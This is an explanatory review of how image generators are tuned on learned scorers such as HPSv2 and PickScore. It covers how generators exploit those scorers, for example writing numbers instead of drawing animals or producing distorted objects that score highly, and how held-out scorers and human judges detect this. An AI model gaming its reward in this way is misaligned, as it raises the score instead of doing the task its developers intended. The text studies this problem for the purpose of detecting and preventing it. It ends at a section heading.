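# Reward hacking, mode collapse and demographic bias in text-to-image models trained on learned scorers

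## How are image generators trained and steered with learned scorers?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Midjourney, is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model imitates that collection, including its dull and clumsy pictures. To push it towards pictures that people would call good, developers add a scorer, which most papers call a reward model. The scorer is a function, usually itself a trained network, that takes an image and most often its prompt and returns one number for quality. Developers can use that number to change the generator's weights or to choose which of several pictures to show the user.

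### From seed to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both kinds make a picture by cleaning up noise. In training, developers mix a real image with random noise and have the network predict what they mixed in. At generation time there is no real image to start from. The program draws an array of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the seed, and the network cleans it step by step with the prompt as its guide. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of a diffusion model as

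$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the half-finished image with $t$ steps to go, $c$ is the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The network supplies $\mu_\theta$, its estimate of a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise of fixed size $\sigma_t$. After the last step $x_0$ is the picture. (In Stable Diffusion the $x_t$ are compressed representations, and a decoder converts the last one into pixels.)

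Flow models draw a straight line between a real image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, so that $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network learns the velocity along that line, $x_1-x_0$, for every point on it. Generation starts at the noise end and takes short steps back towards the image:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Delta t\; v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

This is the standard explicit Euler method for solving differential equations, and *OP-GRPO* (2026) describes it as the common way to sample from flow models. It adds no new noise during sampling. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) points out that the seed and prompt therefore fully determine the image. A user who wants a different image for the same prompt has to change the seed.

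### The scorers and their training data

The simplest scorer is CLIP similarity. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that map both into the same vector space. OpenAI trained it on images and their captions from the web. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's vector, so it measures how well the picture matches the prompt but reflects little of the picture's quality. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that CLIP predicts people's preferences poorly without further training.

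The LAION aesthetic predictor has the opposite gap. It never receives the prompt, so it can't measure whether an image matches it. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, built the predictor as a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors and fitted it to 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest ratings went mostly to artwork.

Preference scorers try to cover both fit and looks by learning from choices. People see two or more images for one prompt and say which they like better. If the scorer gives the two images the numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual model of the choice is

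$$P(x_1 \succ x_2\mid c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

and training adjusts the network until this probability is high for the images that people in fact chose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, released what they call the first general-purpose scorer of this kind. PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, followed within weeks, and HPSv2, from Wu and colleagues, soon after. The newest of the four is the work of Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*.

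| Scorer | Network it starts from | Human judgements in the dataset | Who judged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text network similar to CLIP | 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts | trained annotators | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP-H, a large CLIP | 583,747 choices on 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of a public web app | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images | 57 contractors | Wu and colleagues |
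| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users' own picks | Ma and colleagues |

On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore agreed with the user's choice 70.5% of the time, CLIP-H 60.8% and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%, which is no better than random guessing. (Chance is above 50% because of how the measure credits ties.) Human experts reached 68.0%, so Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman, but they note that the experts, who were friends and colleagues, were guessing the preferences of a stranger without knowing what picture that person had in mind. In the ImageReward data, any two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs. Ma and colleagues respond to such disagreement by having HPSv3 output a mean and a spread instead of a single number. This reduces the effect of doubtful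 labels, but no training method can remove the disagreement itself.

The formula above uses only the difference between the scores of two images made from the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. A preference score therefore ranks images of one prompt, but it gives much weaker grounds for comparing images of different prompts, such as a castle and a bowl of soup.

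Some scorers apply fixed rules instead of judging taste. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts that ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned it into a reward in *Flow-GRPO*. For counting, the score is $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four cups and the detector finds three, the image scores 0.75. For colour and position, an image with the right objects gets part of the score, and it gets the rest if the colour or position is also right. They use a similar rule for lettering, based on how many characters would have to change to turn the text in the picture into the text in the prompt. These rules are exact, but the object detector is a trained network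 with its own biases. Zhang and Liu found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", so the image fails.

The last family of scorers uses vision-language models, which read images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes VQAScore as the probability that such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to output scores directly, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Black and colleagues had used a vision-language model less directly. They had LLaVA describe the picture, then used a text-similarity measure to compare the description with the prompt.

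### Four uses for one number

Developers use scorers to filter training data, train generators, choose or improve images at generation time, and evaluate finished models. Filtering is the least visible use. The aesthetic predictor helped clean the data for Stable Diffusion, so its ratings shaped that model before anyone tuned it on a scorer. The predictor also helped build a later scorer, HPSv3. To represent the top of the quality range, Ma and colleagues collected photographs from the internet and kept the 10% with the highest aesthetic scores in each category, 57,759 in all. Annotators therefore did not see the photographs from that batch with low aesthetic scores.

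Evaluation is also a problem, because a model tuned on PickScore will naturally do well on PickScore. Researchers therefore usually test it with a held-out scorer, one that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, checked their tuned models with four other automatic measures, including ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. But a held-out scorer may not be fully independent of the one used in training, since PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor are all based on CLIP.

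### The training objective

For training, nearly everyone starts from the same objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{c\sim p(c),\ x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big]$$

In words: draw a prompt $c$, let the generator with weights $\theta$ make a picture $x_0$, score it with $r$, and choose the weights that make the average score as high as possible. The expression contains no term for variety and no term for staying near the base model. Many methods therefore subtract a KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving its output distribution away from the base model's. (The distribution that is optimal under this penalty has a simple formula, which matters for the question of variety.)

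The hard part is using a single score, computed after many generation steps, to make useful changes to millions of weights.

### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning offers one answer: try things, and make whatever scored well more likely. To do that one needs to know how likely the generator was to produce a given picture, and for a diffusion model nobody can compute this exactly. Black and colleagues got round the problem in 2023 with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). They treated every denoising step as a separate decision. The probability of a whole picture is out of reach, but each step is a draw from a Gaussian with known mean and variance, and its probability is easy to write down. The gradient of the objective becomes

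$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

so every step on the way to a high-scoring picture becomes more probable in proportion to the final score. The method needs nothing from the scorer except its output. Black and colleagues could even train on the size of the compressed image file. DPOK, a method from the same months, also used policy gradients; by their account it worked with a single preference scorer, mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, and examined the effect of a KL penalty.

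DDPO relies on the fresh noise in each diffusion step. Flow models have none, so there is nothing to explore and no convenient probability to raise. Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, puts the noise back for the duration of training. It replaces the deterministic equation $dx_t=v_\theta\,dt$ with

$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

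where $dw$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The extra term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so that at every moment the half-finished images have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO.

GRPO itself, group relative policy optimisation, comes from the training of language models. For one prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images (24 in the released Flow-GRPO models), and the scorer rates them all. Image $i$ then receives an advantage,

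$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

which measures how far its score $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average. Take a group of four with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation about 0.22, and the advantages come out at roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update raises the probability of the steps that led to the last two images and lowers it for the first two. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the probability of any step much further in one go, and a KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the loop in ten lines: sample a group, score it, normalise, update, repeat.

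Subtracting the mean suits preference scorers well because it cancels the arbitrary constant that their training leaves undetermined for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is less clearly helpful because it can amplify noise in the scorer. A group with scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 gets the same four advantages as the group above, even though such small differences may be only noise.

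Sampling takes the most computation, so Liu and colleagues use only 10 denoising steps while collecting training images and the full 40 afterwards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they report that GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%.

### Gradients through the scorer

Most scorers are neural networks, so one can compute how the score would change if any pixel changed. Policy gradient methods don't use this information. A second group of methods does, passing the gradient from the scorer back through the picture to update the generator's weights.

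Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL (reward feedback learning) along with ImageReward. They had scored unfinished images at each of 40 denoising steps and found that scores were uniformly low up to step 15 but differed between good and bad images after about step 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the final image directly from there, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. To slow overfitting, they mix in the ordinary training loss on captioned images.

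DRaFT scores the finished image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, first sent the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps and found that it can explode. Sending it back through only the last $K$ steps worked better and took less computation, and $K=1$ was the most compute-efficient. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds noise to the finished image several times and sums the gradients, which lowers the variance of the estimate. AlignProp, which *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) groups with DRaFT, also passes gradients end to end through the sampler.

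Using the aesthetic predictor as scorer and 45 animal names as prompts, Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. This measures how quickly the score rises, not how quickly the pictures improve. DRaFT also needs a scorer with usable gradients, so a rule that counts the boxes drawn by an object detector would have to be approximated.

### Leaving the weights alone

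One can also leave the generator unchanged and look for a better seed. A crude way to do this is best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ images from different seeds, scores them all and keeps the top one. Xu and colleagues show examples of images chosen this way from 64 candidates. Kirstain and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt slightly as well as the seed, and found that people preferred the image PickScore selected to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

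Noise optimisation replaces this lottery with a directed search. In ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues presented in *ReNO* (2024), the seed $\varepsilon$ itself climbs the gradient of the score:

$$\varepsilon^{k+1}=\varepsilon^{k}+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon^{k}}\Big[K(\varepsilon^{k})+\sum_i\lambda_i R_i\big(G_\theta(\varepsilon^{k},c),c\big)\Big]$$

$G_\theta$ is the frozen generator, $\eta$ is the step size, and the $R_i$ are the scorers HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, with weights $\lambda_i$. The term $K(\varepsilon)=(d-1)\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert-\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2/2$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the seed, is largest when the seed has about the length of a typical random draw. Without this term, the search could reach seeds unlike any used in the generator's training. Eyring and colleagues use generators that other developers have compressed, or distilled,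 into a single step, so they avoid the long chain of steps that caused problems for DRaFT. The search runs for up to 50 rounds and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods of this kind. They deliberately stop it before it reaches the true maximum, because the highest-scoring seeds may produce pictures that merely exploit the scorers.

Zhang and Liu measured how much of the improvement from Flow-GRPO training could be matched by generating several images with the base model and keeping the best, testing one GenEval skill at a time. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one image from the tuned model matched the best of 4 to 10 from the base model. For spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, even the best of 128 base-model images did not match one from the tuned model. Training with this reward therefore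 taught the generator something about layout, while for the other four skills it mostly removed the need to generate several images.

### What is in use in 2026

GRPO, a policy-gradient method, dominates current research. Zhang and Liu call reinforcement learning after the main training a standard way to improve text-to-image flow models, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers related to Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. DDPO and DPOK are now mainly of historical interest. Hong and colleagues still list ReFL and DRaFT as the gradient-based alternative. Noise optimisation is also still used, partly as a research tool. In 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran ReNO to see in which direction each scorer shifts an image. These are the methods in published research, and the makers of commercial generators may well use others.

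### Three problems

Reward hacking means that the score rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. For example, someone asks for a plain snapshot of a tennis player, and the tuned generator produces an image with lurid colours, a bent racket and a higher score. Loss of variety means that images generated from the same prompt with different seeds become more alike. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a person who asks for a dog ten times gets the same dog on the same lawn each time.

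Papers do not always distinguish reward hacking from a loss of diversity. Clark and colleagues saw their generator settle on one high-scoring image and called it reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues also call a decline in diversity reward hacking in the Flow-GRPO paper. It is more helpful to reserve the term for images that score higher than they deserve, because a generator can lose diversity even when every image it still produces deserves its score.

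The third problem, demographic bias, is present in the scorer before any optimisation. A scorer is biased in this sense if its scores differ systematically with the race, gender or similar attributes of the people pictured, even when image quality and fit to the prompt are the same. For example, it might regularly give different scores to two equally sharp portraits of a doctor, one of a white man and one of a Black woman. Abdel Magid and colleagues list hacking and collapse among the known failures, but observe that scorers have not been tested as rigorously for fairness, and fairness audits are recent.

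## How does a generator exploit its scorer, and how is that detected?

Reward hacking appeared in image generators almost as soon as researchers tuned them by reinforcement learning. Black and colleagues described two cases in an appendix to their 2023 paper on DDPO. In one, the score was the size of the image's JPEG file, with larger files scoring higher. JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine, irregular detail. The generator had been drawing animals, but it began to add speckle and sharp edges, and eventually it produced only noise.

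In the other case, the prompts asked for a number of animals, such as six turtles, and the score depended on LLaVA's description of the picture. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them, and LLaVA took its count from the lettering. Researchers already knew of this weakness from typographic attacks, in which a word written in a picture overrides what the picture shows.

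The file-size scores were accurate, because noise does compress badly, but nobody wants a picture for its file size. In the turtle example, LLaVA scored images incorrectly, and training made that error common. Hacking of learned scorers mostly resembles this second case.

The generator can learn this exploit without any information about how LLaVA works. A few early pictures may happen to contain marks that look like letters, and LLaVA's descriptions of them may happen to include the right number. Those pictures score above average, so the policy gradient makes the steps that produced them more probable. The next batch then contains more such marks, some of them closer to real words, and the process repeats.

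Milder cases are harder to identify. Black and colleagues also used LLaVA to train a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and nearly all the pictures turned into cartoons, although the reward did not specify cartoons. They suggest that pictures of animals doing human things may mostly be cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would involve a quirk of the scorer, and the pictures alone can't show which is right.

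### Why optimisation finds the errors

A preference scorer learns from a limited set of pictures that people have compared. Its errors are moderate on similar pictures. It also scores pictures unlike any of them, but no human judgement has constrained those scores, so some will be too low and others too high. Training moves the generator away from underrated pictures and towards overrated ones. As a result, even a scorer whose errors average out to zero will, on average, overrate the pictures from a generator trained on it.

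Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the error as a gap between the true objective $r^\star$ and the score $r$:

$$\Delta(x_0,c)=r^\star(x_0,c)-r(x_0,c)$$

A picture that scores more than it deserves has a negative gap. They define hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards pictures that raise $r$ while lowering $r^\star$. They argue that strong optimisation pushes a model into regions with little scorer training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Their examples from visual generators include high-frequency grid patterns, duplicated objects and gigantic lettering from models trained to render text. In 3D generation, an object with several front faces can score highly if the scorer uses only flat views.

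Part of the problem arises even close to the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb E[X\mid s]=\mathbb E[X]+\big(s-\mathbb E[X]-\mathbb E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

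If a scorer's noise averages zero and varies as much as quality does, a picture that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better, and noise accounts for the other point. The highest-scoring of many candidates is therefore, on average, worse than its score suggests. But a higher score still means a better picture on average, so as scores rise, average quality rises more slowly but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues measured falls in language models, so simple noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Errors that become larger or more systematic away from the scorer's training data would produce such a fall.

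The search method probably matters too. DRaFT and similar methods follow the scorer's gradient to whatever change raises the score fastest, whether or not a person would notice or like it. A policy gradient can reinforce only the errors that the generator happens to sample. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers suspected methods that use the scorer's gradient were more prone to hacking for this reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, likewise describe reinforcement learning as less susceptible but requiring much more sampling. Reinforcement learning is still susceptible, since DDPO produced both the noise and the turtles.

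### One generator, four rewards

The most detailed study of the problem in image generators is the one that Hong and colleagues published in January 2026. Their generator was Janus-Pro, a model from DeepSeek that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. It is neither a diffusion model nor a flow model, so hacking is not a peculiarity of denoising. They trained the version with 1 billion parameters separately on four rewards:

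- HPSv2, the preference scorer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, with eight scorers tracked throughout. The plot for the HPSv2 run shows only the first 1,200 steps because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

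Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores but clearly lowered the measures of correct composition and fit to the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the reward being trained on but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores, as well as DeQA, which measures technical image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

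The pictures differed in the same way. The HPSv2 model produced vivid backgrounds and colours so saturated that the scenes looked unreal, and adding the detector did not fix this. The Grounding DINO and ORM models produced bare scenes with the requested object in the middle. A detector's score does not reward a convincing background, and a plain background makes the object easier to detect.

Distorted structure appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body that merges into a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether an object's structure is coherent, so a generator can raise any of them without learning to draw coherent objects.

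For the detector reward, the mismatch between metrics is less direct evidence of hacking than Hong and colleagues take it to be. Grounding DINO was only meant to measure whether the right objects are present, so a recognisable cow on an empty field should get a high detection score, however dull the picture. The lower aesthetic score then reflects the choice of a narrow reward rather than a detector error. The malformed objects are better evidence, because a detector that counts a bent racket fully as a racket has scored it too highly.

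Training on a reward may cause the distorted objects in generated images or merely fail to remove them. Hong and colleagues built a detector of such faults, which they also propose as a remedy, and tracked its score during training. The detector's score did not meaningfully improve under the existing rewards. This is consistent with a generator that drew malformed objects from the start and was trained on rewards that did not discourage them. It still counts as reward hacking in the sense that the reward rises while quality does not, but it is a weaker finding than a generator learning to distort objects because doing so raises its reward.

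GPT-4o's ratings of images on the WISE benchmark give mixed evidence of hacking. Training the small Janus-Pro on HPSv2 raised its realism score from 0.355 to 0.452, and training on each of the other three rewards also raised it. In the 7-billion-parameter version, HPSv2 training raised the aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, which makes the larger model the clearer case of hacking. Perhaps the small model started from such a low level that even a flawed reward could improve it. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and may miss some of the same distortions that the reward models miss.

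### Can scorers see a bent racket?

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had found structural faults in only one image. A scorer earned 1 point for rating the faultless image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. Guessing would earn an average of 0.5 points per pair.

| Scorer | Type | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
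|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | preference scorer built on BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | multimodal language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | multimodal language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | preference scorer built on CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | multimodal language model for technical quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
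| Aesthetic predictor | linear model on CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | network for technical quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

The accuracies range from 0.39 to 0.68, but scorers with similar accuracies can fail in quite different ways. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs and rated the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. It usually misses the faults, and when it does, its score doesn't push a generator to add or remove them. HPSv2 never tied, but its split of 108 to 94 is close to chance.

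The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA do worse than chance because they tend to score faulty images above clean ones. The predictor scored the faulty image higher in 118 pairs, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. A generator trained on such a scorer may learn to produce distortions because they raise its score. Several scorers can also fail on the same pair. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290, ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9.

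The test is small, and the two images in a pair can differ in more than the fault. Someone might reasonably prefer a beautifully lit picture with a slightly bent racket to a drab one with a straight racket, but a preference scorer would be marked wrong for ranking them that way. The accuracies therefore measure sensitivity to malformed objects, not agreement with people's overall taste. That sensitivity is still the relevant measure for predicting which faults a generator can produce without lowering its score.

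### Checking with a held-out scorer

The usual way to detect hacking is to rate the images with a held-out scorer. If the gain comes from an error peculiar to the training scorer, the held-out score should not rise. In an early version of this check, Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the aesthetic score of its images. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within the first 25,000 queries to ImageReward. They considered the effect neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

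Zhang and colleagues turned this check into a systematic method, which they call cross-reward generalization. They plot the held-out score against the training score as training proceeds. A curve that flattens or turns down indicates hacking. Comparing methods at the same training score, rather than after the same number of steps, prevents a slow method from looking safer simply because it has optimised less.

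One study tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three set-ups. The first trained on the aesthetic predictor and checked with ImageReward, the second trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, and the third swapped those last two scorers. DDPO learned faster with 100 weight updates per round of sampling than with two, but it also over-optimised more. At the same aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's pictures all had one painting style, while DDPO's shared the same sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish".

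Zhang and colleagues' own method, TDPO, did better in all three set-ups. They suspect that crediting every denoising step with the finished picture's score, as DDPO does, encourages overfitting to that score. They therefore train a small additional network, a critic, to estimate a separate reward for each step, and they update the generator step by step. Some of the critic's neurons respond to the images and others stay dormant. Reinitialising the active neurons every ten rounds reduced over-optimisation further, while reinitialising the dormant ones made it worse. Zhang and colleagues think this is because active neurons retain what the critic learned early in training, while dormant ones limit over-optimisation. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the effect than for this explanation.

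They also compared these variants with a version of TDPO that used a KL penalty. After training on the aesthetic predictor, the version with resets did better on ImageReward than the version with the penalty. This one comparison can't establish how useful KL penalties are in general, because their effect depends on how strong the developer makes them.

Cross-reward curves must be interpreted carefully, for the same reason as the Grounding DINO results. Unlike ImageReward, the aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. A generator trained on it can therefore make pictures that are more attractive but less faithful to the prompt, and their ImageReward scores will fall even though the aesthetic gains are real. A decline in the second score is strong evidence of hacking only if both scorers are meant to measure the same thing.

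### Do held-out scorers share blind spots?

However, scorers that measure the same thing tend to be built on the same pretrained model. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both fine-tuned from the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP-H, as Zhang and colleagues note. In two of their three set-ups, the training scorer and the held-out scorer therefore started as the same network. The other set-up checked the aesthetic predictor, which is built on CLIP, against ImageReward, which is built on BLIP.

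Starting both scorers from the same CLIP model could hide hacking. If the original CLIP maps a straight racket and a bent one to nearly the same vector, both scorers will also confuse them unless the preference data used for fine-tuning contain enough bent rackets. A generator that exploits this confusion would then raise its training score without lowering its held-out score.

The evidence that CLIP is insensitive to structure is indirect and mixed. In the pair test, the two scorers built on CLIP reached 0.53 and 0.42, while ImageReward, built on BLIP, reached 0.68, as expected if CLIP were insensitive to structure. But MANIQA and Grounding DINO, which are not CLIP scorers, reached only 0.39 and 0.58. Evidently, using a different backbone does not guarantee that a scorer will detect malformed objects. The multimodal language models are hard to classify because they often contain an image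 encoder from CLIP or a close relative.

Scorers that share a starting network evidently don't have to move together. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores both rose, but PickScore did not rise consistently, although it started from the same network as HPSv2.

A direct test would train a generator on one CLIP-based scorer, then evaluate its images over the course of training with two held-out scorers, one CLIP-based and one unrelated, and a panel of people. If the CLIP-based held-out scores fell later than the people's ratings, but the unrelated scores did not, the shared backbone would probably be the cause of the delay. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues ran this experiment. Until someone does, a rise in the score from a related held-out scorer is less trustworthy than a fall.

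### Human judges and distance from the base model

Human judgment remains the standard, and people often detect exploitation by looking at the images themselves. Black and colleagues inspected their saved models and picked the last one before the images deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of inspection doesn't scale.

Formal comparisons require many judgements because the differences are small. If people truly prefer the tuned model's picture 55% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level, and as many again for each additional training stage examined. The result also depends on what the judges are asked. HPSv2 learned from human choices to score vivid colour highly, so people who compare two pictures at a glance may reward the same excess. Asking whether the hands and rackets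 are correctly formed, as the annotators of the 202 pairs in effect did, gives a more independent check.

In work on text rather than images, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a large scorer, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the small scorers. At any stage they could compare the score from the small scorer with the "gold" score from the large one.

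They plotted both against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from, which is the distance that a KL penalty charges for. The small scorer's verdict kept climbing as $d$ grew, while the gold verdict rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

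Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which exploitation reduces it, and each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Optimising past this peak makes the output worse while the training score still improves. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

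Developers can make such a plot for diffusion models too, by adding up the distance from the base model over the denoising steps. But distance is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its base than best-of-$n$ does for the same improvement, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the training score. Zhang and colleagues later used the same kind of axis for images.

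The vertical axis is the harder problem. In the language experiment, the large scorer is correct by construction because it defines what counts as good. Nobody has such a scorer for pictures that people will look at, so the plot uses a held-out scorer instead, which may have faults of its own.

### A developer that stopped early

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DiT-Air*, describe reward hacking during the development of a full text-to-image system at Apple. After pretraining and a round of fine-tuning on about 1,000 hand-picked images, they tuned the model on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. They restricted the gradient to half of the 50 sampling steps and trained on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores, to concentrate on the model's weaknesses. Choosing prompts this way assumes that HPSv2 scores are comparable across prompts, which its training does little to ensure. HPSv2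 still occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped training early.

The automatic measures would have given little warning. Between the fine-tuned model and the final one, PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1, the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.21 and CLIP similarity from 34.2 to 34.7. All three are based on CLIP, as is HPSv2. GenEval, which relies mainly on an object detector, also rose, from 79.0 to 82.9, so at least some of the improvement in following prompts was probably real. Only FID worsened, rising from 22.5 to 32.2. It compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Chen and colleagues discount it on the grounds that fine-tuning deliberately moves the model away from ordinary photographs. That is reasonable, but it also means that FID can't be used to distinguish an intended change of style from a harmful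 one.

An average can hide this kind of hacking, because a few bad pictures with very high scores barely affect it. Sorting the outputs by score and looking at the top ones would expose them sooner.

Chen and colleagues report that the shortened training reduced structural distortions, but Hong and colleagues found no meaningful improvement with the same scorer. The two teams used different generators and training methods, and Chen and colleagues give no count of distortions. If both findings hold, Chen and colleagues may have stopped training before the decline that Gao and colleagues measured in text after an initial rise.

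## Why can variety disappear even when the scorer is right?

A flawless scorer would have removed Apple's reason for stopping training early, but the generator could still have lost variety. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore with DRaFT, then prompted the base and tuned models for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, using six seeds. The base model varied the pose and background from seed to seed. The tuned model scored much higher but no longer varied them.

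### The single best image

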